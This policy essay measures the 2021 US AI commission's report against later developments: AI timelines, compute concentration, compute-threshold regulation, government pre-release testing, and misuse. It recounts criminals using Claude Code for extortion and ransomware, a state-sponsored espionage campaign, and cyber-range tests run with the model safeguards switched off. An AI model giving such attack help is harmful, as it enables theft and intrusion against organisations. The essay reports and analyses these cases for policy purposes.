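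The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's estimate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times faster, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

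All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gave much later dates. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with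 a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters was 2047.

The two groups are forecasting slightly different things, but that does not explain a gap of more than 20 years. Lifland and colleagues require a system to beat the top experts, not just most professionals, and still give the earlier date. The cost limit and the requirement that a majority of the panel agree would delay the institute's milestone a little.

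Much of the gap probably comes from the feedback loop. If AI systems that do research speed up AI development, past rates of progress are a poor guide, and forecasts depend almost entirely on whether such a loop has begun. METR's estimate is the best evidence that it has, though it is a single estimate for one company, with a wide range. The panel answered about six months too early to see it. But the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looked too low by May. Its median expert expected agents to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that during the survey.

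### Whether institutions set the pace

All of these dates concern what AI can do, and its effects may come much later. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

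Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated the view for more capable AI, together with Bommasani, the first author of the Stanford study. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology does. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They therefore want to know which parts of the trials could safely be faster, and what regulators would have to change.

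This argument is close to the commission's view of adoption, and the years the Pentagon took to approve a chatbot support it. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. The company has no outside regulator to satisfy or customer to persuade, so the delays that slow hospitals and armies hardly apply. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to keep testing agents on open-ended research as the models improve. If reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, the group's case for a slow transition will lose one of its main supports.

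The institute's panel was split over how large AI's effects will be. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a technology of the millennium. For 2040, the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity and a 35% chance of ranking higher.

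## Computing power and the companies that hold it

Nearly all the models that beat the forecasts came from a handful of companies that could pay for the computing. The commission had partly expected this. In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs, because cutting-edge work needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data. But the commission did not explore what would happen if a few companies held the best models and the government had to rent them, or whether governments could use the amount of compute in a training run to decide which models to monitor.

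### The compute divide

In the introduction to its January 2021 draft, NSCAI called cutting-edge deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "often prohibitively expensive". It added that AI would still not belong only to "big states and big tech", since many tools were free, cloud computing was cheap and newer methods needed less data. Both statements can be true if AI consists of many separate programs. In 2021 a student could use free software and a single rented chip to train a program to find ships, but could not have trained GPT-3, which cost perhaps $5 million to train. Once a general-purpose model can do much of what the small programs do, the companies that can afford to train one compete with everyone who builds small programs. AI tools did spread, as the commission predicted, but largely because companies sold access to their models and some published the parameters,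 which let people run and adapt models they could never have trained.

In its plan for chapter 11, NSCAI described a "compute divide" that had opened since 2012 between large technology companies and elite universities on one side and the remaining universities on the other. As evidence, the commission cited *The De-democratization of AI*, a paper that Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed posted in October 2020. GPT-3 had already made this description out of date. No university, however rich, had trained a comparable model, so the divide was now between a few companies and everyone else.

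The commission also cited a good forecast of training costs. A footnote to the draft referred to a July 2019 blog post by the engineer Yaroslav Bulatov, who projected from OpenAI's figures that within four years the largest training run would cost more than launching a rocket into orbit. He was about right, although the growth trend behind his projection had stalled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the list price of a launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 was then $67 million. The commission used the forecast to show that fewer researchers could contribute, but did not consider what a $100 million model might do that a $5 million model could not.

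In the draft's chapter on innovation, NSCAI listed five ways in which the consolidation of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness:

- Professors were leaving. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors moved from universities to industry, and another 90 split their time.
- A field with fewer participants would become less diverse, and worse at building fair systems.
- Companies answer to shareholders, so they would neglect basic research and national security work that did not pay.
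- Start-ups had fewer ways to grow. Large technology companies had bought 90% of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups between 2013 and 2018.
- Five coastal cities had captured more than 90% of the growth in innovation jobs between 2005 and 2017.

VentureBeat reported that the commissioners kept the argument in the final report. All five points concern the health of American research and business, and none addresses the power a company gains over its customers when it owns one of the few best models, even though the government was likely to be one of those customers.

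The commission was wrong about the direction in which AI research was changing. It wrote in its final plan that the rise of well-equipped firms was shifting research towards applied, "narrow AI" efforts. It cited *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, a 2020 study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found that companies published on fewer themes than the field as a whole and concentrated on deep learning. But the best-equipped firms were building the most general systems, and their products became broader because they had narrowed their methods.

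The commission's case for funding unfashionable methods doesn't depend on this mistake. Machine learning had looked commercially hopeless two decades earlier, and federal grants supported it until computers were powerful enough to run it well. The draft cites a study that traced 82% of the algorithms then in use to federally funded universities and non-profits. That is a good reason to fund research that companies ignore, but it doesn't show who could afford to scale up the result.

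### Federal research money and company spending

In the draft's introduction, NSCAI wrote that even large tech firms could not be expected to compete with China's resources or "make the big investments the U.S. will need". This prediction proved badly wrong. The sentence does not appear in the final executive summary or in the opening letter, where Schmidt and Work express the opposite worry about a few big companies.

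It also conflicts with an endnote in the final plan, where NSCAI put the AI research spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft at $80.5 billion in 2018. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because the five companies' accounts show about that much spending on research of all kinds that year. But anyone who believed it should have concluded that the five companies were already spending two and a half times what the commission wanted the government to be spending by 2026.

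The commission's target of $32 billion a year, to be reached by doubling funding each year, would have brought federal AI funding close to federal spending on biomedical research. The unmet need it documented was much smaller. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides most federal money for computer science, spent $188 million on core AI research and could not fund another $178 million of highly rated proposals. That supports doubling the NSF's AI budget, but a 32-fold rise across the government needs other arguments. Schmidt and Work wrote that the report, if anything, "underplays the investments America will need to make", and they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending, including on shared cloud computing.

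Congress provided roughly $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's schedule required by then, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Company spending, by contrast, rose. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

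| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, as the commission recommended | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| Federal non-defence AI research, actual | $3.3 billion | – |
| Capital spending by four companies | About $410 billion | Up to about $740 billion |

The companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is 23 times the commission's target, but the two sums cover different things. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power connections that last for years. The companies use much of that capacity to run models for customers rather than to train new ones, and some of the spending goes to ordinary cloud services, search or, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The commission's target was for research, which mostly pays for people and experiments, and it left out defence. Still, if only a tenth of the companies' 2026 spending went to training and research, that would be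 $74 billion, more than double the federal target.

Even if the government had followed the commission's advice fully, it would not have controlled the most advanced AI. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's summary of chapter 9, criticizes the government for deploying "few resources relative to commercial investment" and calls for a more balanced relationship between government, industry and academia. No plausible research budget could have restored that balance after 2023.

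The shortfall probably mattered more for other kinds of research. CSIS argues that the government funds early ideas and companies turn them into products. It says companies underinvest in research that mostly benefits others, such as cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers). The frontier companies do fund some of this work, so the disagreement is over how much of it there should be and whether anyone independent can check it.

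### The National AI Research Resource

The commission's main remedy for the compute divide was a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give approved researchers and students subsidised computing, data sets, teaching tools and technical help. The government would combine existing commercial cloud services instead of building a data centre. This would avoid high start-up costs and bring business to the kind of company where several commissioners worked.

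Congress had accepted the first step before the commission finished, telling the NSF in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to set up a task force that would draw up a plan. For the resource itself, the commission asked for $30 million a year to start, plus contributions from companies, and expected the budget to grow with the number of users.

The $30 million a year for shared computing would have paid for six training runs like GPT-3's, at an estimated $5 million each. A run with a hundred times the compute would have used up nearly 17 years of the budget, though the commission never meant the resource for runs of that size. In the same plan, the commission asked for $25 million a year for data sets at the Department of Energy and another $25 million for an "open knowledge network", a public store of facts that AI systems could draw on. Together these would have received more than the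 shared computing, which fits the weight the commission gave to data elsewhere. It also asked companies to donate $1 billion over five years for AI education, data and computing. That is $200 million a year, far more than it asked Congress to spend on the resource.

The NAIRR Task Force (2023) published its plan two months after ChatGPT came out. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), or about $430 million a year. That is 14 times the commission's figure, probably because the plan was more detailed and based on a better idea of what the research needed. The four companies plan about $2 billion a day in capital spending for 2026, so the entire six-year programme would cost less than a day and a half of that spending.

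The resource began in January 2024 as a pilot, partly on donated technology. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth over two years and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, so a programme intended to loosen the companies' hold on computing relied on them from the start. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the resource as a national approach that has outgrown its pilot, run by the foundation with 13 federal partners. The NSF now lists models and training among the resource's services, alongside computing and data.

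University researchers still have very little computing power. Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* (2026) reports that academics typically have between one and eight AI chips, while researchers in industry may have thousands. A leading chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses a third of that, the efficiency OpenAI assumed in its 2018 estimates, then eight chips would need

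(3.14 × 10²³) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ seconds

to repeat GPT-3's training run, which is three years and nine months. A thousand chips would need 11 days. So a typical academic group in 2026 could not reproduce a model from 2020 within the length of a normal research grant, although it can do a great deal with models that others have trained. Newer chips shorten these times, but companies have them too.

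Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* adds that the price and scarcity of the best chips also hold back government bodies, which struggle to adapt large models or even to use them heavily, and that many universities lack the staff to use computing time if they get it. The commission had anticipated the staffing problem better than the chip problem, since it considered talent the scarcest ingredient.

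### Depending on the companies

In its plan for chapter 11, the commission wrote that federal buying power could not compete with a global consumer market. It noted that the five largest US technology firms had revenue ten times the government's annual information technology budget of $90 billion. It concluded that agencies should become easier to sell to, with simpler contracts and more flexible access to classified buildings.

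In the draft, the commission also warned against assuming that commercial innovation could simply "spin-in" to government applications. Commercial language models more or less did, as the Pentagon's chatbot portal shows. The warning was sound for systems that guide weapons, where few commercial products exist.

The commission warned that if a strategic industry lacks competition, a single wrong bet by the leading firm can endanger the whole country's position, and it cited Intel's delays with a new generation of chips as an example. To reduce this risk, it proposed helping start-ups through up to ten regional clusters, each with about $50 million a year from public and private sources. These clusters would not have produced a new frontier company, because one large training run soon cost more than a cluster's annual budget.

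New companies nevertheless reached the frontier. OpenAI was five years old when it released GPT-3, and its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021, the year of the commission's report. Both needed wealthy partners, Microsoft for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. The commission was too pessimistic about newcomers but right about where they would have to get their computing power. The government now has several suppliers of frontier models, but having several protects it less if they all rely on the same few data-centre owners.

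Specialists have been slow to take up the question since. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* observes that US policymakers have concentrated on AI safety, data centres and China, and given comparatively little attention to the market in which companies produce AI. *Who Will Make Money on AI* makes the same criticism of people who work on national security. The commission did no worse than later specialists, and it wrote before there was much of a market to study.

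### Compute as a thing to measure

The commission treated computing power mainly as something to supply. In its chapter on chips, it wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China, which shows that it saw hardware as an issue between nations.

A few years later, regulators also began using compute to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. They chose it because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The formula that gives GPT-3's total works for any model of the same type. A very large run also needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, so few companies can attempt one, and hiding one would be hard.

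Tracking the largest training runs was possible in 2021. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's compute in the paper that the commission cited, and a duty to report any run of that size would have affected only a few companies. In its plan for chapter 11, the commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect and publish figures on digital skills by region and demographic group, but it made no comparable request for a count of the largest training runs.

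President Joe Biden introduced such a duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected its parameters from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but California used the 10²⁶ threshold in a state law on frontier AI later that year.

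The European Union set a lower threshold in its 2024 AI Act. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The table uses the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and its cost column assumes GPT-3's estimated price per operation. Chips now do more work per dollar, so actual costs are lower.

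| | EU line, 10²⁵ | US line, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, compared with GPT-3 | 32 times | 318 times |
| Parameters | About 290 billion | About 910 billion |
| Training tokens | About 5.8 trillion | About 18 trillion |
| Cost at GPT-3's price | About $160 million | About $1.6 billion |

In January 2021, a careful reader could have projected that the next step would be a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Such a model falls between the two thresholds. European regulators would presume that it was risky, but Biden's order would not have required its maker to report it.

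Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A rule based on it treats Gopher and Chinchilla alike, though Chinchilla is clearly better. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from smaller training runs, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute on each question, which happens after training. Thresholds are best used to decide which developers to question first, with tests of the finished model to determine how dangerous it is. The commission had proposed research on such tests, and the government could have used a threshold to decide which models to test.

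### Seeing models before release

The government needs a company's cooperation to test a model before its release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a launch.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's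 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

The government and the companies therefore depend on each other. Agencies need the companies' models, which the government did not pay to develop and could not quickly replace, while officials can keep a model off the market with laws written for other purposes. The commission had recommended modernising export controls to protect American technology from competitors, and by 2026 the government had also used them against an American company's product.

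The new arrangements are much less open than the commission's own work. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how officials choose which models to examine or what counts as failing.

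## Misuse by individuals and small groups

Governments want to see new models before release largely because of what users might do with them. The commission warned several times about dangerous users such as criminals and terrorists, though it wrote little about language models. But it did not consider that one person might get expert help from a general-purpose model that a company offers to the public.

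### The commission's warnings

In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work predicted that "states, criminals, and terrorists" would mount AI-powered cyber attacks and add AI software to commercial drones to make "smart weapons". In the executive summary, NSCAI wrote that cheap commercial AI was reaching rogue states, terrorists and criminals. Its examples ranged from lethal drones to deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or recordings made with AI.

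The January 2021 draft was blunter, and in its introduction NSCAI wrote that many security uses of AI would take only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise". Hackers already had AI-enabled tools and malware that changes its form, and anyone could download deepfake software. The commission also expected cheap, lethal drones to become common, citing Azerbaijan's use of Turkish and Israeli models against Armenia in 2020. That forecast came true within two years, when drones became everyday weapons in Ukraine, though language models had little to do with it.

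Chapter 1 of the final report, NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era*, sets out five threats and a response to each.

| Threat | What the commission expected | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Information operations | "A million individualized messages" in place of one message to a million people | A 24-hour operations centre; research on detecting fakes and proving where media come from |
| Data harvesting | Adversaries combine bought and stolen data to track and coerce individuals | Stronger data protection; closer screening of foreign investment |
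| Cyber attacks | Faster, stealthier and more automated attacks | AI-enabled defences; a joint planning centre |
| Attacks on AI systems | Adversaries fool, poison or copy the systems Americans rely on | A national assurance framework; teams that attack the government's own systems |
| Biotechnology | Pathogens engineered to be more lethal or to target a genetic profile | A broader National Biodefense Strategy |

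Nearly every culprit the commission named in the draft of this chapter was a government or a company close to one. The draft mentioned Taiwanese claims that China had tested AI propaganda on the island's 2020 elections, Russia's destructive NotPetya cyber attack of 2017, and the Chinese genetics company BGI. It referred to non-state adversaries only in general terms and described no crime by a lone offender.

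The tools the commission considered were also specialised. For deepfakes, it had in mind generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fakes while another tries to spot them. For cyber attacks, it cited programs that use reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in software. Someone who downloads a tool like this gains one ability. A thief who could neither program nor write good English once needed accomplices to do both, but now a subscription to one general-purpose model might be enough.

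This difference affects which remedies make sense. The commission wanted teams of testers who would try to make AI systems "violate rules for appropriate behavior", a good description of how companies now test their chatbots. But the testers' job was to protect the government's own systems from attack. In this chapter, the commission did not recommend that companies test what their models would do for a malicious customer.

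The commission had some excuse, because in January 2021 OpenAI still decided who could use GPT-3. But the GPT-3 paper, which the commission cited twice in its draft, has a section on misuse, where Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and fraud among the activities that better language models could assist. They considered people with little skill as well as state-backed groups. They had also watched online forums after the release of GPT-2 and found some talk of misuse, but few experiments and no successful misuse. That was a reason not to panic in 2020, but the commission could still have asked what would change if the models improved.

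### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where commissioner Jason Matheny had been founding director, were already studying part of that question. CSET published their results in May 2021, two months after the final report, as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. OpenAI had given the researchers free access to GPT-3, which they tested on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In most of the tests, a person wrote the prompt and picked or edited the best of GPT-3's output.

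| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Write a medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after further training |
| Rewrite a news article to fit a different view | Reasonable, though the test was small |
| Invent new conspiracy stories | Imitated the style of QAnon easily; effect on readers unknown |
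| Target members of a religious or racial group | Credible messages within minutes, with stereotypes and racist language |
| Change people's opinions | Shifted survey answers on two international issues |

In the last test, people read five short messages about sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by researchers. The share who opposed sanctions doubled. This is a striking result for so little text, but survey answers may not reflect a lasting change of mind, and people choose what they read outside a survey.

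CSET concluded that GPT-3 would let the people running a disinformation campaign produce far more messages of moderate to high quality, but would not replace all of them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers thought no existing system could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. But GPT-3's known faults mattered less in propaganda than elsewhere, since a campaign can use text that rambles or takes extreme positions. CSET called its results a low-end estimate, because real propagandists would have more money and fewer scruples.

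The researchers advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than try to determine whether a machine wrote them. The commission had proposed detecting fakes and certifying the origin of authentic pictures and recordings, but certification does little against short plain-text messages.

Like the commission, CSET's researchers thought mainly of governments. They judged that China and Russia could deploy an algorithm like GPT-3's, and that training and running such a system would be harder but almost certainly possible. In September 2021 Breaking Defense described the CSET work as showing how individuals and non-state groups could use such technology too. Kreps (2021) wrote in *Democratizing Harm* that cheap off-the-shelf AI was giving a range of non-state actors access to drones, cyber attacks and online influence campaigns that only well-funded states could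 have managed a few years earlier. The commission had cited an article she co-wrote on automated social media accounts, but *Democratizing Harm* appeared in November, a month after the commission dissolved.

### Deepfakes, fraud and propaganda

The warning about deepfakes came true, but ordinary people have been the main victims. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes fraudsters' growing use of deepfakes. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, criminals clone voices or faces to impersonate executives and relatives and persuade victims to transfer money. They also use fakes for identity theft and blackmail. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues.

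Deepfake pornography mostly targets women and girls. The same review gives an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and 15% of British adults report having seen such material. The 96% figure matches a count that the company Deeptrace published in 2019, before the commission issued its interim report. The commission could therefore have known that deepfakes were mostly used to abuse private individuals, but it treated them as a foreign propaganda problem. Its proposed operations centre would not have helped a parent who got a phone call in a child's cloned voice.

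The evidence on AI-written propaganda is more mixed, though fears that it can persuade people look justified. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by GPT-3 with real propaganda from Iran and Russia. About 24% of Americans who read neither agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with about 47% of those who read the real articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's.

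Persuasive text is useful to a propagandist only if it reaches an audience. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts behind several covert influence campaigns, and its investigators did not generally find that AI had brought the campaigns more engagement. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it has an interest in reassuring the public. Still, the finding fits CSET's view that countermeasures should target the distribution network. The commission's forecast of a million tailored messages is now technically easy to fulfil, but nobody has shown that such a campaign has changed an election or a policy.

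The federal government has meanwhile lost interest in countering disinformation. The intelligence agencies opened a centre on foreign malign influence in 2022, much as the commission had recommended, but the director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down. The agencies' 2026 threat assessment gives AI far more prominence than the two previous ones but leaves out disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That probably reflects the administration's priorities more than any change in the threat.

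### Cyber attacks

In early 2025, Google's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported that attackers were using generative AI to speed up and enlarge their attacks but had not yet developed novel capabilities with it. Google thought defenders were still ahead "for now".

The evidence changed in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment, sometimes more than $500,000. Another person, based in Britain, was selling ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and apparently could not have made it work without Claude. These cases come close to what the commission had left out, a person with limited means who gets the kind of help a team would provide from a commercial product.

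In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored. The group used Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the work and got into a small number of its targets. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) describes another case, in which the attacker needed more than 1,000 prompts to direct Claude Code through a data theft. The attacker still had to know what to ask for, but the theft took far less expertise than it would have by hand.

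All of these cases come from companies or investigators who caught the attacker, so they show that such misuse happens but not how common it is.

#### The British tests

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do. The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

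The AI Security Institute then built a more difficult network, Zero Energy. Its designers hardened it, reviewed its security and did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The run counts for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

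| Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11; a technical fault stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168, which a criminal gang or a teenager could afford.

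However, the price does not mean that anyone with $168 can break into a company. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards and was attacking an unmonitored network. They provide little evidence of how hard it is to get past those safeguards.

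The institute believes its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The commission had no equivalent, but a threshold like this would have fitted easily into its testing plans.

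Safeguards also work only on models that stay on a company's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can watch what users ask it or close their accounts. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautioned that this does not show whether published models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, an individual could have a model similar to the Astra models, without working safeguards, in 2027.

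#### A different route to the same threat

The commission was right that AI would make cyber attacks faster and more automated and let more people carry them out. But it expected attackers to use specialised programs and malware that changes its own form. The most alarming attackers of 2025 used a general model sold to programmers, and the Astra models are general-purpose too. The commission allowed for this, writing that it was "uncertain which methods will dominate". It also knew that language systems could write code, but did not mention this in its discussion of cyber attacks.

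The commission's advice on defence has held up better than its account of the attackers. It warned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure" and urged the government to fix basic weaknesses first, as well as build AI-enabled defences. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) similarly concludes that limiting access to the strongest models may buy time, but that long-term security depends more on resilient systems because the capabilities will spread anyway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

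### Biological weapons

The commission's gravest warning, and the hardest to check, is about engineered pathogens. It wrote that AI might allow someone to design a pathogen to be lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. The draft tied this to Russia's nerve agents and China's large genetic databases, so here too the commission was thinking of states with laboratories and scientists. It wanted to make biosecurity a "top-tier priority" in national security, which was good advice whoever the attacker might be.

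Since then, concern has shifted to less sophisticated attackers. State weapons programmes already employ experts and gain relatively little from a chatbot, but a person with some scientific training and no colleagues could gain much more if a model can give the advice an experienced scientist would. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) examined how far such fears were warranted, and said the answer depended on the state of American biosecurity and on which technical abilities AI would gain next. In a Hoover Institution report covered by The Washington Times (2025), the bioengineer Drew Endy described a future in which "anyone, anywhere" could manufacture biological products.

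Experiments on whether language models help people plan biological attacks have moved from reassuring to ambiguous results. In January 2024 RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, compared teams that planned a hypothetical attack with and without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high on a similar planning exercise as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July.

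Both experiments tested written plans, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's advice may or may not make up for the lack of them. Investigators have not publicly traced any biological attack to help from an AI model. The companies took precautions because they could not rule out the risk, so the precautions are not evidence that harm has occurred. Being unable to rule out a threat this severe is a sensible basis for action, and the commission reasoned the same way about engineered pathogens with even less evidence.

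## Alignment and loss of control

AI can do damage that neither its makers nor its users intended. The commission treated this danger mainly as a question of reliability, meaning whether a system would do its job, and wrote a whole chapter on it. Researchers who work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, also worry that a very capable system might pursue something else, but the commission wrote very little about this.

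### Justified confidence

The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence in a system the more they depend on it. In its summary of chapter 7, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commission asked officials to consider how much confidence in the machine is enough, given the circumstances. It also argued for caution on practical grounds, warning that if AI systems fail often or unpredictably, commanders will not adopt them, Congress will not fund them and the public will not support them.

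The chapter covers five areas.

| Area | Problem | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems are brittle at the edge of their competence, and nobody can easily tell where the edge is | Research on security, robustness and interpretability; designs that limit the damage when a part fails |
| Human-machine teaming | People trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others | Long-term research in national security laboratories; regular training |
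| Testing | Methods for older systems give too little assurance about AI, and agencies have no common measures | Continuous testing at the Pentagon; standards and metrics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Leadership | Only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI | A full-time senior official in each security agency and armed service; a standing body of experts |
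| Accountability | Agencies have trouble seeing how their systems behave in use | Monitoring, audits, appeals, and a way for staff to raise concerns |

In a footnote, the NSCAI acknowledged that there was "less science" to explain why, when and how AI systems fail than for other kinds of system.

The details show that the commission had in mind systems built for a single task. It described failure in terms of false positives and false negatives, which fits a program that finds ships and can report one that isn't there or miss one that is. In another footnote, it suggested labels stating the narrow task a system was designed and tested for, with new tests whenever someone wanted to use it for another purpose. An agency could easily write such a label for the ship finder, but nobody could write one for GPT-3, because its users kept inventing new tasks. An agency that followed the rule strictly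 would have had to run new tests almost every time someone typed a new kind of request.

### Human control of weapons

Chapter 4 deals with autonomous weapons and the risk that AI causes wars to start or spread by accident. The commission accepted autonomous weapons as long as they were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorised their use. It was stricter about nuclear weapons, holding that only humans should be able to authorise a launch. It wanted the United States to affirm this publicly and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

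It also wanted talks with both countries about escalation at machine speed. Suppose two navies each run software that reacts to the other's movements. One ship turns, the other side's system classifies the turn as preparation for an attack and locks on, and the first system responds. Both systems may work as designed and still start a battle that neither government wanted, before any officer understands what is happening. In its draft introduction, NSCAI expected AI to shrink the time for such decisions from minutes to seconds.

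The nuclear recommendation has held up well. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

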